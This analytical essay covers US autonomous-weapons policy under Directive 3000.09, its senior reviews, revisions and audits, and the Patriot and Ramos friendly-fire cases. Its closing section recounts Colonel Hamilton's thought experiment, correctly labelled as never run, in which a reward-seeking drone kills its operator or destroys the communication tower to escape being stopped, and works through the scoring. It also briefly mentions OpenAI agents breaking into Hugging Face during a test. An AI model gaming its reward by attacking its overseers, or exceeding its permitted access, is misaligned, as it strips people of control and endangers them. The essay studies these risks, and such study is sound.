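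Two papers draw opposite conclusions from the breadth of the American definition. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that it includes mundane, decades-old weapons, and warns against "chasing phantom concerns". *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) treats this breadth as a defect, because rules written for older automatic weapons miss the risks of newer ones that rely on modern AI. It proposes defining the newer weapons by how they behave.

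The history shows that autonomous weapons aren't new, but it does little to answer worries about future ones. Shooting at missiles over open sea is an easy task for a gun, and forty years of success at it is little evidence that a drone can tell a fighter from a civilian.

Horowitz and Kahn would ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. They see autonomy as a spectrum, with a weapon's place on it depending on both the technology and how people choose to use it. This describes the weapons better but is awkward for lawyers, who eventually have to decide whether a rule applies.

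The biggest dispute is about software. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still think of the autonomous weapon as the drone, although important decisions are increasingly made in the program that commands it. They would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as software. They say this would cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill".

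Those two tests give different answers for the agent that proposes targets. It fails the first because it cannot engage anything without an officer's approval, but it passes the second because its proposals can lead to a kill. The existing text may also cover more than Bondar and Mande suggest. If a program picks a target and launches a missile at it with no person involved, no operator has selected the target, so the program and missile together already seem to count as an autonomous weapon. The gap appears when an officer approves everything on the list, because on paper that officer has selected each target.

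### No will, no revolt

JASON implies, without formally arguing, that existing weapons cannot revolt because they have no will. To revolt, a machine would have to set its own goals and turn against the people who run it. Existing weapons follow rules and cannot set goals, and they are not even an early stage of a machine that could revolt.

JASON was right about the weapons it listed. A Phalanx, for example, will not choose to stop defending its ship. The claim about early stages is less certain. A drone that follows rules may teach engineers nothing about general intelligence, but any software someone later installs on it could fire its weapons.

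The directive's categories don't measure anything like will, so they can't settle the matter. The Phalanx counts as autonomous under the directive, though Horowitz describes weapons like it as running on old-fashioned, mostly deterministic programs. A language-model agent that can break a broad task into steps nobody specified may fall outside the policy.

The Verge objected almost immediately, in *Scientists advising the US military say fears of an AI existential threat*. It said the difference between two kinds of autonomy "seems trivial" to someone standing in front of a machine gun that will fire if it can't understand them. In its view, it mattered more that responsibility had passed from a human to a machine.

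Military writers usually reply that it hasn't. The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* divides command into authority, responsibility and decision-making, and argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine while remaining in command. The commander might order it to destroy targets in a defined area with no civilians, and would be responsible for whatever it did there. Horowitz adds that the alternative to precise weapons was the area bombing of the Second World War, in which the crews' free will did not help the people they bombed.

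The reply is right that a gun can't bear responsibility. But the choice of whom to shoot has moved from a human sentry to the gun, and that can matter a great deal to the person being challenged. A human sentry might notice that the intruder is a lost child or can't hear the question, whereas the SGR-A1, as JASON describes it, listens for a password. This is a serious objection to the gun, but it doesn't refute JASON's inference, because a sentry gun that shoots a child has not rebelled.

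One objection that does threaten the inference is that a system can pursue a goal harmfully without having a will or being conscious. A chess program has no desires, yet it works towards checkmate and blocks its opponent's attempts to prevent it. A far more capable program with a badly chosen goal and control of weapons might likewise block attempts to switch it off, an idea made famous by the story of a simulated drone that attacked its operator. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* quotes a warning that AI's long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all", a question that applies even to machines that aren't conscious.

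Neither of JASON's two meanings fits a machine well if people give it a goal and it works out the means for itself. It has no will in JASON's sense, because people set the goal, but nobody has written the rules it follows. Some defence analysts want such machines. Bondar and Mande write that future drones should be able to work out how to achieve a given goal, including the route, the target and the method of attack. OpenAI agents showed the problem with letting a machine choose its own means in a civilian setting when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

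Horowitz and Kahn reply that autonomous weapons and the safety of the most advanced AI are different problems. Software on a battlefield drone has a narrow job. They see no clear benefit yet from putting a language model in a weapon, and doing so would greatly increase the testing needed to show that the weapon worked. A munition that can only recognise radars can't plan, so it can't scheme to keep itself switched on.

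That is convincing for munitions but much less so for the software that directs them. Horowitz and Kahn rely on people to decide what happens after a program recommends a target. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to make decisions at every stage from detecting a target to striking it. If they are right, the system most likely to pursue a goal in ways its commanders didn't intend would be a planning program in a headquarters, possibly with no weapon of its own.

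## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

A weapon's category matters mostly because it determines who must approve the weapon. Directive 3000.09 assigns duties to engineers, officials and commanders, nearly all of them meant to prevent attacks on unintended targets. The U.S. Department of Defense calls such an attack an "unintended engagement" and lists possible causes that include coding errors, jamming, decoys and human error. The list does not include machines with hostile aims, although testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive is the Pentagon's main response to the fear that weapons will kill the wrong people, and it has very little to do with the fear of a machine revolt.

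### The rule, step by step

The one-sentence standard requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Separately, anyone who orders, directs or carries out an attack with such a weapon must take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

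The armed service that owns the weapon also has to test it in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, that failures will be rare and limited, and that the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it has to break off the attack or get more input from an operator. Operators need controls they can understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

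The department's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never shooting.

Weapons that use AI must also comply with the department's five ethical principles for AI. One of these requires engineers to make it possible to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour, which is the closest thing in the directive to a safeguard against loss of control.

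Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt groups also need approval from senior officials at two stages. The first review comes before "formal development", roughly when a programme moves from trying out technology to engineering a product. The second comes before fielding, when the department makes the weapon available for real operations. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises these officials.

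Neither review applies to early research, and "fielding" does not include tests, exercises or experiments. A laboratory can therefore build a prototype that picks its own targets and fly it on a test range without approval from any of these officials.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
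2. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people on board, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.
3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft, again only against equipment.
4. Autonomous weapons that use neither lethal nor physical force, and only against equipment. A radar jammer is an example.

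The second exemption covers a Phalanx gun defending its own ship. Exempt weapons still have to meet the human judgment standard and pass the tests. Officials also have to document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the design standard or testing, and a separate paragraph still requires the service to have lawyers examine the weapon.

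Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or anything that isn't a weapon system. The cyber exclusion matters most for the fear of losing control. If the Pentagon built an agent to break into an enemy's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, the directive would not apply to it.

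### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive allows autonomous weapons, though people often believe it bans them. The Congressional Research Service corrects "a number of news reports" on this point and states that US policy doesn't prohibit developing or using such weapons. Most of the directive's section on reviews explains how to get them approved, which would be pointless under a ban.

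According to the Congressional Research Service, the human judgment the directive requires is a broad involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can exercise that judgment hours before the weapon finds a target. People also commonly misread the directive as requiring a human "in the loop" to choose every target, but that phrase doesn't appear in it.

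Misreadings of the policy were common before its 2023 rewrite, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Lawfare, a site on national security law, reported that some Pentagon leaders mistook the senior review for a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" against autonomous systems.

### A radar-hunting drone goes through review

Suppose the Air Force wants a small drone that flies to a set area, listens for enemy air-defence radars for up to two hours, and dives into any it finds. Because nobody picks out a particular radar in advance, the drone is an autonomous weapon, like the Harpy.

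Staff would start with the directive's flow chart and find that the drone qualifies for none of its exemptions. Nobody has already approved a weapon that is substantially the same, and the drone can attack targets that no operator selected. It doesn't defend a base, a ship or another vehicle under supervision, because it goes out looking for targets with nobody watching it. It also doesn't avoid lethal and physical force, because it attacks by exploding. If it jammed radars instead, it would meet this last condition and be exempt, even though it would search for its targets in the same way.

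So the drone needs the first senior review, in which the three officials have to verify seven things. The design has to let commanders exercise judgment, perhaps by letting them set the search area, the time limit and the types of radar. The drone has to stay within those limits, or break off or get further instructions from an operator. A drone with no radio link can't get instructions, so it would have to disarm itself or crash somewhere harmless when its time ran out. Its method of choosing targets has to account for the risk to everything else in the search area, such as the radar at a civilian airport.

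The other four checks cover protection against failure and tampering, plans for realistic testing, plans to follow the AI principles if the drone uses AI, and a preliminary legal review.

At the second review, the officials would need evidence instead of plans. Testers would need to have tried the drone under realistic conditions, which for this weapon would surely include decoys that imitate a radar. Engineers would need to have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Crews would need training in what it can and can't do, and someone would have to monitor for changes in the surroundings or the data that could make it fail. Lawyers would also have to complete their review.

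The approval covers only the uses the officials considered. If the Air Force later wanted to send the drone over a city instead of a desert, or have it attack communications vans as well as radars, it would probably have to go through both reviews again. Commanders in the field can't make such a change on their own.

A commander exercises the human judgment before the drone flies, by deciding that the area it will search contains, on that day, enemy radars worth destroying and little else that it could hit by mistake. If one of the radars is on the roof of a school, nobody will get a chance to notice before the drone hits it. The directive doesn't set a minimum level of judgment, so the reviewers could still approve the drone if they thought the commander's decision involved enough for a weapon of this kind, or they could decide that it didn't.

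### Why the drafters left the word open

The US government explained in an August 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" would suit every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the circumstances, and even between functions of the same weapon.

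There is a good argument for this. An anti-ship missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond, and there are usually few bystanders at sea. A crew that had to approve every shot might lose the ship. A drone searching for fighters in a town has more time, but it could kill far more people by mistake. A single rule for both would be either too strict for the ship to defend itself or too loose to do much for the people in the town.

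But this only shows that no single level suits every situation. The Pentagon could have set different levels for different situations. The exemptions already do this roughly, since a supervised gun skips the review if it shoots at missiles but not if it shoots at people. The Pentagon could also have required, for example, a live radio link for any weapon that attacks in a populated area.

Human Rights Watch objected that neither the 2012 directive nor the 2023 version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides. The Arms Control Association also noted that the 2023 version left the phrase unexplained. Human Rights Watch prefers "meaningful human control", the stricter standard that many governments want in a treaty.

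The complaint about who decides is only partly right. For weapons that need the senior review, the reviewing officials decide, since they must first verify that the design allows for appropriate judgment. For exempt weapons, the service that builds them decides. The complaint about what the word means is much stronger, because the reviewing officials have no definition to apply. Vague standards can work in other fields. Drivers have to take "reasonable care", which nobody has defined exactly, but courts publish their decisions, so over the years people learn what counts. The Pentagon does not publish its reviews, so outsiders can't learn from past cases what "appropriate" has meant in practice.

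Human Rights Watch raised some of its objections with a Pentagon official at a briefing for civil society on 30 January 2023, five days after the new version took effect. It pointed out that the drafters had deleted several references to "control", including a warning about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The official replied that they did this "for technical accuracy". The official explained that people kept asking what control meant and how it differed from judgment, so it was "cleaner" to remove the word and concentrate on judgment.

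This is reasonable as a point about drafting, and the 2023 text still includes the danger in different words, as "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". But people had also been asking what "appropriate" meant, and the drafters kept that word, still without explaining it.

### A review that nobody is known to have used

It is hard to tell whether the standard constrains anyone, because there are almost no known cases of officials approving or rejecting a weapon under it. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. Before the 2023 rewrite, Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that this was still the case. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023),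 a spokesperson said that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

A decade without a review could mean that the services didn't want any weapons that needed one. They had plenty of exempt weapons to build, and the technology for anything more ambitious was immature. It could also mean that they wanted such weapons but the prospect of a review deterred them, as the remark in Lawfare about a barricade suggests. If so, the vague rule restrained the Pentagon more than its critics expected, by discouraging proposals rather than rejecting them.

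That kind of restraint depends on misunderstanding, and it would fade once people learned that approval was possible. The 2023 rewrite was partly meant to teach them that. Human Rights Watch suspected that the rewrite's more specific procedures might help speed up the development of autonomous weapons.

### What changed in 2023

A Pentagon official called the rewrite "a clarification, not a major change" in the department news story on which ASDNews based *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Horowitz had predicted this, and told an interviewer, in a remark quoted by CSIS, that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with the flow chart, the working group and the ethical principles among the additions, but found no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

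Some of the smaller changes matter, though. The U.S. Department of Defense's text of 2012 differs from its successor on these points, among others:

| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who has to approve | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Limits on an attack | The time the commander intended | The time and area the commander intended |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons meet the requirements | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
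| Exempt defensive weapons | Those protecting bases or vehicles with people in them | Also those protecting drones, and networks of defences |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on drones that lose their radio link | Must not pick new targets | No separate rule, but a weapon meant to pick new targets would normally need senior review |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate paragraph requires a legal review |

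The limits on area are a real improvement, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged. But the new exemption for weapons that protect drones loosens the policy, and that change is probably important now that armed forces are buying drones in bulk.

Human Rights Watch also objected to replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more accurate, since no test can rule out every failure. But "sufficient" is another word that the directive leaves officials to interpret.

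Human Rights Watch's objection to the new definition of an unintended engagement is weaker. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators didn't mean to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. The group worried that this left out cases where a weapon hits the right target but harms civilians nearby. The Pentagon official said the change was meant to broaden the definition, and the new wording also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so it still covers excessive harm to bystanders.

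### The claim that a memo removed the standard

In early 2026 Human Rights Watch made a more serious accusation. Its *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon AI memo issued in January "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. If this were true, the Pentagon would have dropped its central rule on autonomous weapons in a document about adopting AI faster.

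The evidence is against Human Rights Watch's claim. The Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy when it updated its briefing on 26 March, more than two months after the memo, and it dated the directive's latest revision to January 2023. In June, Bloomberg News reported that the policy required weapons to allow for appropriate levels of human judgment. When Trump ordered changes to the directive that month, he treated it as a policy in force. Human Rights Watch qualified its claim with "apparently" and didn't quote any passage from the memo that removes the requirement.

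Human Rights Watch also argued that the memo's push for "Military AI Dominance" conflicted with the standard, and this worry is harder to dismiss. A secretary can weaken a flexible rule without repealing it. Officials who know the secretary wants weapons quickly may come to accept less human judgment as "appropriate", and nobody outside the Pentagon would be able to tell.

### A doctrine in which AI acts first

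The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates each action. It also describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg article that NDTV republished. AI would shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it, and commanders would need its help to keep their advantage.

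In the directive's terms, this is a move from semi-autonomous weapons to supervised autonomous ones. The directive has allowed supervised weapons since 2012, without senior review for defence against missiles and with senior approval for most other uses. The doctrine prepares commanders to make more use of this existing permission. It can't loosen the rule, because it ranks below a directive.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" but didn't explain which decisions are critical. The statement may well describe what US forces do today, but the directive does not require it. With the required approvals, the department could field a weapon with no human in the loop and fully comply with its own policy.

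The same official said the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, which does both in automatic mode. The definition of AI in US law is arguably broad enough to include the Phalanx, although the Pentagon could reply that it runs on old-fashioned programs and is not AI.

The doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". It says that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. The 2018 white paper, by contrast, defended the existing standard because it was flexible. At least some people in the Joint Staff seem to want firmer guidance for AI than the word "appropriate" gives them.

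### The overdue update

Trump signed NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026, so its 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 fell on 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how a "relatively obscure" document suddenly became central to an argument in Washington over whether the government had adequate guardrails for AI in bombing.

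The order gives few details about what the new version should contain. The White House asked for yearly reviews to keep up with AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities", for systems that respect the chain of command, and for consistency with the memorandum's general policy. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum, so Hegseth has no instruction to keep or remove it.

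The general policy could support either a looser directive or a stricter one. Its section on adoption calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who saw the senior review as a barrier could cite this as a reason to cut it. But the section on assurance requires all AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and a controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct. Read strictly, that requirement would be tougher than the present directive, because nobody can monitor or correct the radar-hunting drone once it has flown out of radio range. The White House probably did not intend this reading, and officials could say that correcting the next drone's software satisfies the requirement.

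Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, discuss a memorandum that makes the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for AI. The directive already works this way, since everyone who approves a weapon under it belongs to the department. Critics trust this arrangement less. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

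By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published a new version of the directive. It may have finished one without releasing it, but that would be unusual, because it released both the 2012 and 2023 versions. The secretary would also have to tell Congress about a new version within 30 days. Until one comes out, the January 2023 version is the best guide to the rules.

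Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving ahead with its plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a one-page memo of 30 November that sets target dates. The project's leaders are to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of December, and the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. None of the dates Vincent lists concerns the directive.

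The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers. Many of these will be remotely piloted or semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from senior review. But under the 2023 text, every new type of attack drone that chooses its own targets would need two senior reviews. A review process that had not handled a single case by the time of the rewrite might then have to handle many, and this will put pressure on whoever writes the update to speed up the reviews or widen the exemptions.

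### Ten projects under audit

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a congressional audit of ten AI projects, a rare account of how the Pentagon follows its own guidance. According to KJZZ, the ten weapons and tools use AI for tasks such as recognising targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

Although four of the ten officials surveyed reported requirements out of line with the 2021 tenets, most of the teams had taken "at least initial steps" to follow them. Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations. This may be a good sign, since testing is meant to find risks, and a team that reports none may not have looked very hard.

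More worryingly, three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. For some AI projects, a lack of monitoring would only go against the advice in the 2021 memo, but Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for weapon systems because the service has to notice when changes in the design or surroundings call for new tests. If any of those three projects is a weapon, an official who helped build it did not know whether it would get the monitoring that the department's own policy requires.

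The survey shows that the guidance had not reached everyone who was supposed to be using it, five years after the department issued it. It can't show that four in ten Pentagon AI projects ignore the guidance, because it covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and one person answered for each. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out.

The officials said they would do better with more access to people who know the guidelines, but there are very few such people. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI Division, which helps teach the guidelines, to hire ten staff. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the shortage and clarify what the office overseeing its AI rules is responsible for and when it should meet. The Pentagon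 agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

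## Accidents rather than revolt: how defence describes the danger of its own systems

Directive 3000.09 treats an attack that goes wrong as a failure of engineering, training or circumstances, and most people in defence talk about the dangers of AI in the same way. The machine breaks, an enemy fools it, or its crew trusts it too much. None of these failures involves a machine with goals of its own. Armed forces have had accidents with automated weapons for decades, so this view can be checked against experience, unlike JASON's forecast about AGI.

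### Why neural networks are hard to trust

JASON spent a whole chapter on unreliability in 2017, several times the space it gave to existential threats. It used the engineers' nickname "ilities" for the qualities that make a product dependable, such as reliability, maintainability and "debug-ability" (how easily someone can find and fix a fault). Deep learning was generally weak on these. It wasn't clear that engineers could verify neural networks in the usual way, by showing that the software does what its specification requires. The group called this a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems, where someone has to answer for the result.

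Part of the problem was that the field was young. JASON used a scheme that Mary Shaw had proposed for software in 1990, in which a technology starts as a craft, becomes a commercial product made by following procedures that seem to work, and only later becomes an engineering discipline with a science behind it. JASON placed AI early in the second stage. Some kinds of software had already reached the third, so this part of the problem might go away with time.

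The rest may be harder to solve. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually trace a fault to particular lines. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure sets automatically. If engineers train two networks on the same examples in a different order, the numbers will differ, and the networks will probably disagree about some unusual inputs. Nobody can predict from the numbers how either network will respond to every picture it might encounter.

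JASON's example was a photograph of a panda, which a network identified correctly with 57.7% confidence. A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers, three million of them for a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Someone who knows the network's settings can calculate which small change to each number would push the answer most directly towards "gibbon". Researchers calculated this pattern of changes, multiplied it by 0.007 and added it to the photograph. The image still looked like the same panda to a person, but together the tiny changes made the network identify it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

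This is an extreme case of brittleness, the tendency of a system to work well on familiar inputs and then fail abruptly on inputs that a person would find only slightly different. Such failures can happen without a clever enemy. JASON also discussed self-driving vehicles, which have to cope with snow, windblown rubbish bins and old lane markings left beside new ones.

Brittleness makes test scores hard to interpret. Researchers usually keep back some of their data, try the finished system on it and report how often it was right. But the data may not resemble a battlefield, and an average score counts all mistakes equally, though some are far worse than others. A program that mistakes one kind of lorry for another could score the same as one that mistakes an ambulance for a tank. Companies had found it very hard to predict all the worst mistakes, so JASON wanted military testers to look for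 failures outside the expected conditions. Finding such failures is also one purpose of the realistic testing that the directive requires.

JASON also suggested making a neural network one component of a larger system, with other components supervising it. In many weapons a person already supervises the machine, but this helps only if the person notices when the machine is wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

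Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, defined automation bias as over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor a machine poorly and do whatever it recommends. Hawley, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, had been part of a team that investigated why Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

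Patriot dates from the early 1980s, long before the boom in deep learning. Its radar tracks objects in the sky and its computers identify them. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the results as icons on a screen. Patriot also sends a coded challenge to aircraft, and friendly ones are supposed to reply with the right code. The Army originally intended Patriot for use against aircraft, but since the 1991 Gulf War had used it mainly against ballistic missiles.

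In the first shootdown, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. In the second, it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The fighter's crew believed the battery was an enemy one and bombed a radar.

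The Army's official reports on what each crew did were classified. Hawley concluded that, in a sense, the crews had done what their training and Patriot's culture taught them to do. That culture emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Crews had practised routines by rote but had little training in judging confusing situations, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that Patriot's tactical control officers had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

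The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, published a short summary of its own investigation. It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but identified three shortfalls. The equipment for exchanging identification codes had "performed very poorly", as it already had in many training exercises. Different air defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews who had learned to trust the software, was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

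### How a tiny error rate kills people

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30-day campaign, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights per missile, which the Defense Science Board rounded to 4,000 to one.

Suppose that Patriot correctly recognises all nine missiles, but mistakes a small fraction *e* of friendly flights for missiles. It will then raise about 41,000 × *e* false alarms, and the share of all its alarms that are false will be:

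41,000*e* / (41,000*e* + 9)

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 on average | 4% |

The third row matches what happened, if we count only the mistakes that ended in a shootdown. US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, an error rate of about 0.005%. But they made only 11 engagements in the whole campaign, so those two mistakes were 18% of the total, a rate that Hawley called unacceptable. A crew could correctly believe that the system almost never misidentified a friendly aircraft and still have nearly a one in five chance of being wrong each time it fired.

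This calculation is simplified, since some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several. The Defense Science Board considered how often a battery might observe a friendly aircraft. With 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, there could have been up to about 2.5 million such observations, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce two or three mistakes.

The mix of objects in the sky therefore matters as much as the quality of the software. Patriot crews had trained for a heavy missile attack, in which the Board thought automatic operation would be necessary. If thousands of missiles had been coming in and only a few hundred friendly aircraft had been flying, the same error rate would probably have harmed nobody, and a crew that stopped to check every alarm might have let missiles through. It was reasonable to trust the system under those conditions, but much less so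 in the war the crews fought.

The Board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success", since none of the ballistic missiles that attacked the coalition caused damage or deaths. Its solution was to change the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control, rather than to give up automation. Hawley quotes a further recommendation that crews should train on confusing scenarios containing surprises.

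Hawley's findings make it harder to claim that humans remain responsible for the use of force. He warned against putting too much blame on the crews, because the causes went back years, to decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects in the air. The developers did not fully address the problem in their software upgrades, and the crews' training didn't cover it. As the Army automated more of the work, the operators became supervisors of a machine, but nobody properly redesigned their job. The person formally in charge of each battery wasn't well placed to catch its mistakes.

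### A human who shot the wrong people

Human judgment also fails, sometimes for similar reasons. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. His platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, but his men hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

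As in the Patriot case, all the information Ramos had pointed the same way, and he trusted it. He thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor reports and flagging contradictions. But he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, because it takes judgment to tell whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He believes AI can compute probabilities but lacks this judgment, and that more data won't change that.

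His example supports using AI as an adviser better than it supports this broader claim. It shows that an experienced leader with good information can make a very bad decision, but it is little evidence of whether a machine would do worse. Ramos mentions former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among those who argue that more data and computing power will close the gap. Even if they are right about recognising objects, a demonstration on photographs wouldn't show that a system can cope with an enemy trying to deceive it.

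Ramos is also too optimistic about autonomous weapons in the air. He accepts that they may work in uncluttered environments, including "structured airspace", where he thinks objects are easy to tell apart. But both of Patriot's fatal mistakes involved aircraft, at a time when the airspace over Iraq was crowded with friendly planes and the equipment meant to identify them often failed.

Ramos's case makes a better argument about responsibility. As soon as he learned of the mistake, he told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which a machine can't do. A commander can accept responsibility for a machine's decision, but this may be little more than a formality if the commander had no real chance of catching the error.

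### The simulated drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London about a drone that seemed to do more than malfunction. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* quotes the society's account of the talk at length. Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving final permission for each attack. The drone earned points for destroying sites, and in his account it killed the operator because the operator sometimes told it not to attack.

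Hamilton said the trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator. It responded by destroying the communication tower that the operator used to stop it from attacking.

The story spread rapidly on social media and in the news. Al Arabiya's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator* (2023) repeated the coverage's description of the drone's "highly unexpected strategies to achieve its goal". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found a widely shared tweet that presented the story as fact, without mentioning Hamilton or using the word "simulation", although the attached screenshot did.

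But the test had never happened. An Air Force spokesperson denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society that he "mis-spoke". He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, whose origin Full Fact could not trace. Hamilton still stood by its lesson. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) quotes him as saying that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome".

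The story therefore isn't evidence that a military drone has ever turned on its operator. It does illustrate how a badly specified goal could make attacking the operator worthwhile, and some simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys. It finds ten sites and the operator forbids it to attack four of them:

- If it obeys, it destroys six sites and scores 60.
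- If it kills the operator and destroys all ten, it scores 100.
- If the trainers add a penalty of 50 points for killing the operator, the same behaviour scores only 50, so obeying is better.
- If it destroys the tower instead and then attacks all ten sites, it scores 100 again, because nobody thought to penalise that.

Hamilton's talk of points and "reinforced" behaviour suggests reinforcement learning, which JASON explained in its 2017 report. Engineers give a computer a score to maximise and let it try out actions, generally in a simulation. Its first attempts are mostly useless, but it gradually learns which actions raise the score. If the drone happened to hit the tower in some early runs and scored higher afterwards, training could reinforce that behaviour without the drone hating anyone or even knowing what an operator is.

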